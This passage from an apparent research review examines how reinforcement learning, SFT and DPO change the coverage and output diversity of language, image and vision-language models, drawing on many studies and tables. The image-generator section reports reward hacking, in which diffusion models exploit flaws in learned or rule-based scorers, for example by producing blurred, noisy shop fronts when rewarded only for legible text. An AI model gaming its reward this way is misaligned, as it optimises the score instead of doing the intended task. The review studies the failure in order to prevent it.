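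Stopping early is a simpler option. After five epochs, W-RF had lost much less coverage than after 20, and its pass@1 was only 0.6 to 2.9 points lower. All these results come from single runs of one 7-billion-parameter model on one training set, so small differences between the methods may not replicate.

Some of the gain in first-attempt accuracy may not come from better reasoning. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from short RLVR runs to presenting answers in the expected form. When they graded more leniently, accepting any response that contained a correct boxed expression, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

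### Do the losses hide new abilities?

Chen and colleagues object to the conclusion Yue and colleagues drew from falling coverage. If training lets the policy solve some new problems but makes it fail on a larger number it could solve before, pass@256 falls even though the policy has learned something new. Chen and colleagues tracked these gains and losses on AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved 711 others at least once.

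After two epochs, the policy solved 70 of the 265 problems. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711. The policy gained new solutions early in training, then lost some of them along with many old ones.

A single new success is weak evidence of a real gain, because an unchanged policy is equally likely to produce it in either set of 256 samples. If there are five successes in total, the chance that all five come after training is only about 3% for an unchanged policy. At epoch 20, only 3 of the 38 gains had at least five successes after training, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five under the base model. Requiring five successes therefore raises the ratio of losses to gains from 4 to more than 10. A few gains look real, but they are far too few to show that training broadly extends what the policy can solve.

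A second objection is that earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of tasks. ProRL, which presents a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, proposes this as a possible explanation and reports much longer training on a wider mix of tasks.

Long runs can fail in other ways. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), scores on programming problems dropped sharply in one run, and progress stopped in others as the KL divergence from the reference model suddenly rose. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the KL penalty eventually outweighs the reward and stalls learning. ProRL therefore replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point. It clears the optimiser's stored state at the same time.

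ProRL's developers reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which found that the model could solve 48 new problems after training but could no longer solve 175 others. Prolonged training can clearly make some problems solvable, especially logic puzzles, but in this case there was still a net loss.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. The teacher supplied solutions that the smaller model would rarely have found by itself. In RLVR, by contrast, the policy must produce a success before it can be rewarded for one.

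Part of the dispute depends on what counts as new. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so the chance of even one success in 1,024 attempts is only about 0.1%. If training raises each step's success rate to 95%, the policy completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice only the trained policy can complete the task. Sharpening can therefore increase coverage on long tasks, and benchmarks of short problems may not show this benefit.

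### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. This becomes a serious problem when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. With 8,192 attempts, it would almost always get the problem right at least once.

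*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such successes explain why base models appear to catch up. Its alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times, and the researchers compared three rules for accepting a chain: at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or a unanimous vote.

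They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO model trained from it. The base model caught up with or overtook the DAPO model on ordinary pass@k, but the DAPO model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The claim that training improves CoT-Pass@K at all values of k therefore holds for the two AIME sets but not for all five benchmarks.

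Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO raises the probability of sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of outputs contain sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 10% of the rest do. In a large group, the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound outputs and −0.36 for flawed ones.

But GRPO still rewards a lucky correct answer as much as a soundly reasoned one, and in this example 31% of the rewarded outputs have flawed reasoning. The proof also doesn't establish how many different sound solutions the model still produces after training.

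Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing problem. They removed AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model sometimes answered correctly without reasoning, and the curves followed a similar pattern on the 18 of 30 that remained. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of its six problems, and the trained model for four of its six. The sample is tiny, but it shows that guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's successes.

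The judge in Wen and colleagues' study could also favour the trained model because its solutions are longer, even if they are no sounder. The judge had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as incorrect reasoning, so it might accept fewer of the base model's brief solutions. Wu and colleagues measured the same two models on AIME 2024 and found that responses averaged 1,247 tokens before training and 6,908 after. Wen and colleagues did check some verdicts by hand, and they acknowledge that relying on a model as judge is a key limitation.

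Programming problems allow a cleaner comparison, since code that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross on these problems too. However, Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron report, which found that the trained model kept its advantage at large k on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. Counting lucky guesses therefore exaggerates how much coverage training removes in mathematics, but excluding them doesn't settle whether training adds abilities.

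### How far the small-model results carry

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the slides for a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in models of up to 72 billion parameters and in Magistral Medium, which they describe as near the frontier in mid-2025. They limit their claim to current open-source RLVR, which they say "rarely" expands what a model can solve.

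Larger training runs may behave differently. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning recipe steadily improved MAI-Thinking-1 over a long period. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, whereas the 7-billion-parameter run levelled off after five epochs. But accuracy gains alone don't show whether coverage grew or shrank.

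Frontier systems have also produced results that are hard to describe as retrieving familiar solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Later that year, another OpenAI model solved ten problems with no progress on their main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each.

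These results show that a trained system can find new proofs, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed, because such systems also differ from small research models in size, pretraining and the amount of computation they use on each problem. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same frontier model before and after it, on the same problems and with the same number of attempts. A success rate also can't be calculated from successes alone, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

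## Which stage of training removes the diversity

Many chat and reasoning models go through two other stages before reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, does this without a separate reward model. An evaluator who compares only the finished model with the base model can mistake diversity lost in SFT or DPO for a loss from reinforcement learning.

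### Early evidence against two different stages

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more similar in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning than after SFT. A third measure, based on how often the summaries implied or contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

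Diversity fell further when Kirk and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty, even though a stronger penalty should in principle protect diversity. Their comparison began with the SFT model, so it could not measure any diversity already lost during SFT.

The SFT loss itself can narrow a model. For a prompt x with example answer y*, SFT minimises −ln π(y* | x). Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the minimum by giving y* a probability of 1. With one example per prompt, repeated passes through the data push the model towards that answer, even if there are many other good ones.

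In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on maths problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Late Gemma checkpoints increasingly repeated the same sequence of arithmetic operations as well as the same final answer. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader set of solutions. Its outputs also became less varied, but its pass@k still improved, though more slowly.

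*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on MATH-500. Before any reinforcement learning, going from moderate to excessive SFT raised pass@1 from 15.2% to 15.8%, but lowered pass@k from 30.5% to 27.0% and token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024.

Dang and colleagues found a cheap way to undo most of the damage. They took the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch and a later one, and averaged each of the model's weights:

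w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late

The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and matched or exceeded the later checkpoint's pass@1. Starting reinforcement learning from it also gave higher accuracy with less data than starting from either an early or a late checkpoint. This fits the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, which has no built-in tendency to restore breadth that SFT has removed.

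### One base model, three training pipelines

These experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't show which stage matters most in a full pipeline. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured each step of a controlled pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based steps had different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

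Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a much larger comparison using Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. They tested 13 models, all with 7 billion parameters:

- The base model.
- Three Think checkpoints, taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
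- Three Instruct checkpoints from the same three stages. The SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning traces removed.
- Six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, and used four metrics:

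| Metric | How it works | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Counts distinct word sequences across the outputs, adjusted for length | 0 to 1 |
| Semantic | 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of outputs, using numerical representations of their meaning | Near 0 when all outputs mean the same |
| Logical | 1 minus the average of P(one output implies the other) − P(it contradicts the other) | 0 for mutual implication, 1 for neutral, above 1 for net contradiction |
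| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ · ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the scaled similarity matrix | 1 for identical outputs, 16 for 16 unrelated ones |

The Vendi score has the same form as the effective number of strategies, but it counts outputs that differ in meaning, even if they use the same method. It uses the same similarities as the semantic metric, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

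This is how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removes essentially all of the diversity that the Think models lose, while in the Instruct models DPO also removes a large share. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little left to remove from the Think models, because the preferred and rejected answers were already close to what the model usually wrote.

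Instruct's SFT stage began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct row continues from Think's SFT result. Diversity fell from 100% to 38% after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The wider range of sources in Instruct's SFT data is a plausible reason for the 24-point rise, although retraining a narrowed model on any new data might restore some diversity.

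### Reinforcement learning's small average effect

The average loss of diversity during reinforcement learning is small, and more than half of it comes from one task, GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On that task, reinforcement learning removed 37 points of the Instruct model's diversity. GSM8K answers are easy to verify, and the feedback loop described earlier would be expected to favour the most common correct solution. The Think model lost almost no diversity at this stage, but its diversity on GSM8K had already fallen to 30% of the base model's.

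The 93% retained by RL-Zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these runs barely changed the model's performance. Their first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. The RL-Zero model trained on instruction following is a better example, because reinforcement learning improved it without reducing its diversity. Its accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether outputs obey instructions such as a required format, rose from 44.7% to 59.7%. Its semantic diversity also rose, from 0.349 to 0.397 over all outputs and from 0.333 to 0.371 among correct ones.

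An independent study with a different metric supports the overall ranking of stages. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, had a separate language model read ten responses to the same prompt one after another. Their score measures how unpredictable a response remains once that model has seen the others, multiplied by how plausible the responses are. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the previous generation of the family:

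| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about 76% of the total loss of diversity on the first set and 63% on the second, while RLVR accounts for 5% or less on both. Some of the drop at SFT may come from formatting, since the base model received bare prompts and the later checkpoints received prompts in a chat template. Most of the prompts were open-ended, so these scores are weak evidence of how RLVR affects the diversity of solutions to maths problems.

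### Wrong answers removed, correct answers made more alike

To separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct outputs, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers. D_a covers all 16 outputs, and D_c covers only the correct ones, for problems with at least two. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a)

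By their calculation, 83.4% of the drop in diversity on IFEval remains when only correct outputs are counted, compared with 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Most of the variety lost on IFEval was therefore among acceptable answers, while most of the loss on MBPP came from programs that didn't work.

The exact shares depend on how the averaging is done. Dividing the average drops for the final Instruct model gives higher figures on most tasks:

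| Task | D_a, base → Instruct | D_c, base → Instruct | Share from these averages | Share reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% for mathematics |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | less than 10% |

IFEval is highest and HumanEval, another programming benchmark, is lowest under both methods. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, and because the base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, which leaves few correct programs to compare. In all four rows, D_c also covers different sets of problems before and after training, because it includes only problems with at least two correct outputs, and a stronger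 model has more of these.

Losing diversity does not necessarily reduce coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. With 16 attempts, every model in the study had 94% to 97% coverage on GSM8K, including those that had lost most of their diversity. However, lower diversity was associated with smaller gains from majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points.

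Most of that difference arises because a model that is already 93% accurate has little to gain from voting. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among correct outputs gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. They conclude that this diversity determines the benefit of repeated sampling. However, a vote counts only final answers, not how varied the correct solutions are, so the extra diversity may only be a sign that the more diverse model's mistakes were more scattered.

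### More varied words, more similar stories

The choice of metric can reverse the result. On WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas, the final Think model compared with the base model as follows:

| Metric | Base model | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Logical | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 |

In the Think model's stories, lexical diversity more than tripled, while semantic diversity fell by almost two thirds. A language model acting as judge still preferred these stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

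The base model's lexical score may be low partly because the model repeats itself within each story, which reduces the number of distinct word sequences even if the 16 stories are about different things. Low sampling temperatures tend to encourage such repetition. At a temperature of 1.0, its score rose to 0.36, still less than half of the Think model's.

The logical metric can show differences between models that the semantic metric misses. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested values, the final Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. But the Think model's answers contradicted each other slightly more than they implied each other, with a score of 1.04, while the Instruct model scored 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's answers reflected several points of view or were just inconsistent.

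### How much the training data explain

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the composition of the training data determines when diversity disappears. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of data composition, because the Think and Instruct models differ in their teachers, in whether the training examples contain reasoning, in their preference data and in the checkpoint from which SFT began. A direct test would repeat the training and change only the number or variety of teachers.

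In a narrower but more controlled experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, using data that always favoured the same side. With SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback alike, that side came to dominate the models' answers, and the models got worse at taking the other side when told to. One-sided data can therefore narrow a model under any of the three methods.

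Another possible explanation is the format, since a Think model reasons before it answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but in their per-task scores it did recover on summarisation. On Reddit posts, semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose sharply on two sets of news articles. But the summaries were much worse. On the Reddit posts, the judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On most other tasks diversity changed little, so the format explains at most part of the loss.

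The study also scored only final answers. Two solutions could reach the same answer by different reasoning and still look nearly identical, so the results don't show how many strategies the Think models kept. The study tested only the base model at a second temperature, where its average semantic diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323. That difference is small next to the losses in the stage table, but trained models might respond differently to temperature. Every checkpoint had 7 billion parameters, and larger models might lose diversity at other stages.

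### More usable outputs from the same number of samples

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preference tuning by counting only outputs of acceptable quality. They call their measure effective semantic diversity. For programs it is

(number of distinct valid programs) / (number of programs sampled)

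Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 108 prompts, using Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and versions of them trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The prompts described only an input format, so the model decided what the program should do. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code differed.

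All the post-trained groups scored higher than the base models. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations above SFT models. DPO's advantage over SFT on this task was small and not statistically significant. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

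For stories, each pair's score is the two quality ratings multiplied together, then by how dissimilar the stories are. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT and base models, even though their stories were more alike before the adjustment for quality. Suppose two base-model stories each have a quality of 0.5 and a dissimilarity of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.20. Two stories with a quality of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of only 0.4 score 0.32. The measure is useful to someone who wants good stories, but a higher score doesn't mean the range of ideas has grown.

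These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who also found more correct outputs and less variety among them. Which effect matters more depends on how many samples a user can afford. Suppose one model writes valid programs 25% of the time, spread evenly over 100 different programs, and another does so 75% of the time but knows only 12:

| Programs sampled | Distinct valid programs, first model | Distinct valid programs, second model |
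|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 320 | 55 | 12 |

After 32 samples, the number Shypula and colleagues used, the more repetitive model has produced more distinct programs. By 320 samples, it has stopped producing new ones, while the other model still does.

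## Image generators and vision-language models

People who use an image generator often ask for several pictures from one prompt and choose between them. If the pictures are nearly identical, users have little to choose from, however good each one is. Reinforcement learning causes this loss of diversity in image generators as well as in language models, although the two produce their outputs differently.

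### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model starts with pure random noise and removes it in small steps, often several dozen, until an image that fits the prompt remains. Flow models are close relatives that follow a smooth path from noise to image. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each step as a decision:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
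- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in a form that covers both kinds of model. The next image follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The network determines its mean, and the noise schedule sets its variance.

A flow model is normally deterministic once its starting noise is set, so there are no alternative actions to compare. The Flow-GRPO method therefore adds randomness to each step. GRPO then works much as it does for text, applying each image's advantage to all the steps that produced it.

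Token entropy has no useful counterpart in diffusion image generators. Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, whose entropy depends only on its variance. The noise schedule fixes that variance, so the entropy of each step stays the same even if all the finished images come to look alike. To detect a loss of diversity, evaluators have to compare the finished images.

### Two failures with one preference score

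Few image prompts have a correct answer that a program could check, so many developers train on a learned preference score such as PickScore. PickScore's training data came from a web application where people wrote prompts and picked which of two images they preferred for each. Training on such a score can fail in two ways.

The model can learn to exploit flaws in the scorer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learned score is accurate only for images like those it was trained on, and that reinforcement learning can quickly lead a model to produce other kinds of images. Rule-based scores have a similar weakness because they check only one aspect of an image. When He and colleagues rewarded a model only for legible text, it produced noisy shop fronts with blurred backgrounds.

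In the other failure, the model produces images that look alike. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained SDXL with PickScore as the reward and prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images scored highly but lacked the base model's variety of poses and backgrounds.

Jena and colleagues call both failures reward hacking, but a better scorer would fix only the first. They prove that if nothing restrains the model and one image scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest average reward always produces that image. Ties for the top score are very unlikely with finely graded scores like PickScore's, so image generators face the harder case described earlier, in which a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability.

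### Why the KL penalty weakens for lost images

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the second failure during GRPO training. They converted finished images into DreamSim embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when people would judge two images similar. The region the embeddings covered shrank steadily.

A KL penalty slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it. The penalty in effect adds −β · ln(π/π_ref) to the reward of each sampled image. This term is a bonus for images that have become less likely than under the reference model, but it applies only when the policy samples such an image.

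Suppose one type of image makes up 10% of the reference model's output. If its share falls to 5%, each such image earns a bonus of 0.69β, which averages 0.035β over all samples. If its share falls to 0.1%, the bonus rises to 4.6β, but only one sample in a thousand earns it, so the average is 0.0046β. So the push to bring the images back is weakest when they have almost disappeared. Once the policy stops sampling them, they provide no training signal.

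### DRIFT's three changes

Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO:

1. For each prompt, the model generates twice as many images as it needs. Training uses only the half that lie closest together in DreamSim space.
2. During training, the method adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. The noise is strongest in the early denoising steps and then fades.
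3. Each image earns a bonus for its average distance from the other images in its group. The method caps this bonus, converts it into an advantage of its own and adds it to the ordinary one.

Training on the most similar images preserves variety. Liu and colleagues say this is because it removes images with unusually high or low rewards, which would otherwise concentrate the policy too quickly. The narrower spread of rewards can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which scales small differences back up. Another possible explanation is that images in a tight group tend to share a composition. Their advantages average zero, so the update favours better versions of that composition without taking much probability from other compositions.

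Training on eight images selected from the 16 generated per prompt gave higher diversity and reward than training on all 16. DreamSim diversity was 0.582 compared with 0.468, and reward was 0.730 compared with 0.536. Generating the extra images made training 28% slower than generating only eight and training on all of them.

Adding noise to the prompt during training increased diversity, but adding it only when generating the final images brought no noticeable gain.

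Liu and colleagues claim that the third change leaves the best policy unchanged, citing a classic theorem about adding rewards for intermediate progress. That theorem requires the added term to be zero (or at least constant) in the final state. Here the term equals the finished image's diversity, so it can change which image is best. With a bonus weight of 0.5, an image with a reward of 0.85 and a diversity of 0.6 beats one with a reward of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.2. The method has to change the best policy to move the target away from a single image.

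### How much diversity DRIFT keeps

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each model generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. These are the results after training on PickScore, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | SD 1.5: reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | SD 3.5-M: reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
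| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

DRIFT lost about half as much diversity as GRPO on the older model and two thirds as much on the newer one, as measured by DreamSim. It lost about four fifths as much on both models when measured by the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images.

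Liu and colleagues report diversity gains of 3.88% to 81.42% "at matched alignment", that is, at equal reward. Each figure is an average over five or six competing training methods for one diversity measure. The lowest gain is in the Vendi score of SD 1.5 trained on HPSv2, another preference score, where one competitor did better than DRIFT. The highest is in recall, the share of the base model's range of images that the trained model still covers. Recall averaged 0.10 for the competing methods and was 0.17 for DRIFT, compared with 1 for the base model, so most of that range was still missing.

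The rewards in these comparisons were not actually equal, because DRIFT's was higher than every competitor's. It therefore improved on them in both respects, on average. The published gains over GRPO also match those listed elsewhere in the paper for the diversity bonus alone, so the main results seem to leave out the other two changes. With all three, the reported gain in DreamSim diversity over GRPO on SD 1.5 is 83.5% instead of 49.8%. (The same row lists a 127% gain in reward. Starting from GRPO's 0.59, that would exceed the maximum of 1, so the baseline must be different.)

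DRIFT's bonus directly rewards DreamSim distance, so measuring diversity with DreamSim favors DRIFT. On SD 1.5 with PickScore, its average gain over competitors was 36% in DreamSim diversity but only 9% in the Vendi score. The table reports the same reward used for training, so it can't show whether the model exploited the scorer. The SD 1.5 models were trained only on the names of 45 common animals, although the gains over competitors persisted on a larger set of 100 test prompts.

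### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, deals with the two failures separately. To limit exploitation of the scorer, it applies a KL penalty only to images whose training score looks too high. It ranks each image within its batch by the training score and by two other scores that the model isn't trained on. If an image outranks 90% of the batch on the training score but only 20% on average on the other two, the difference of 0.7 suggests that the training score is wrong. Penalising the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences was enough to prevent most of the damage. Like ProRL, GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy.

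To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between that image and its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image at a distance of 0.20 counts four times as much as an equally good one at 0.05. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. DRIFT adds its bonus rather than multiplying by it, so an unusual but bad image can still benefit. The cap is meant to limit this.

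He and colleagues trained SD 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. PickScore and HPSv3, a newer preference score, played no part in training:

| | GenEval (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
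| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With plain GRPO, both the unseen scores and diversity fell. The selective penalty recovered much of each loss, and diversity weighting then raised diversity above the base model's, but HPSv3 stayed below its starting value. The ordinary penalty gave the best unseen scores, but that model learned much less of the task.

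A model trained with GARDO on prompts with one to nine objects drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty and 1% for the base model.

When Liu and colleagues trained models on PickScore, a learned preference score, GARDO achieved higher reward and diversity than GRPO but lower reward and diversity than DRIFT. He and colleagues' main experiments used rule-based scores instead.

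### Frontiers and unseen scores

Further training usually raises reward and lowers diversity, so comparing one checkpoint from each method can be misleading. Researchers therefore plot the reward and diversity of many checkpoints. A checkpoint is on the reward–diversity frontier if no other checkpoint is at least as good on both measures and better on one. One method is clearly better than another if it has more diversity at every level of reward. If the two methods' curves cross, the choice depends on how much reward the user needs.

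A better algorithm can improve reward and diversity at once. In a test on four animal prompts, *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) found that PPO, an older algorithm, produced the least diverse images every time. With the paper's own method, LOOP, sampling more images per prompt increased both.

A batch of images can have a high average reward even if some of the images are bad. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) point out that if a method maximises λ times total reward plus μ times diversity, one extra unit of diversity makes up for a loss of μ/λ in reward. A batch can then score well because it includes one strange, poor image. They instead plot diversity against the reward of the worst image in the batch.

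Images can also become near-copies of each other without any training. Some generators work on several images at once and repeatedly copy the more promising ones while dropping the rest. As the pressure towards high scores increases, the chance that all the remaining images are copies of the same one approaches 1.

Scores not used in training help reveal when a model is exploiting its reward. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SD 1.5 with seven methods until its aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the results on 12 other measures. With DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, PickScore fell from 21.29 to 20.99 and a measure of visual diversity fell from 0.646 to 0.601. With their own method, SGPO, the same measures rose to 21.56 and 0.653. The final aesthetic scores were only approximately matched, ranging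 from 5.96 to 6.07, and SGPO's was near the bottom.

SGPO applies the preference score only in the middle of denoising. Jena and colleagues found that early steps determine the broad kind of image and later steps add detail, so leaving the score out of the early steps should protect variety in composition.

A score not used in training isn't fully independent, however. PickScore and the HPS scores Jena and colleagues used are both versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, so they may fail to detect the same flaws. Measures that compare a model's images with the base model's, such as recall, fall if the model adopts a new style, even if its images are as varied as before. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares only how spread out the two sets of images are.

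### Models that reason about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so a verifier can check its final answer. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. They measured the share of problems solved within one, two or four attempts. They estimated the diversity of strategies by embedding each written chain of reasoning with a separate model and averaging the distances between pairs of embeddings.

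The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models gained far more from additional attempts. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model's average rose from 40.1% with one attempt to 56.5% with four. The average for Vision-R1, the strongest of the trained 7B models on the first attempt, rose only from 49.1% to 52.8%.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the difference with two problems that Vision-R1 failed. On a geometry problem, Vision-R1 always set up equations and made mistakes solving them, while the base model also tried the simpler approach of checking possible answers. On a problem that required counting many objects, Vision-R1 listed them one by one, while the base model sometimes used a shorter process of elimination. Because these failures were selected, they show that such differences occur but not how common they are.

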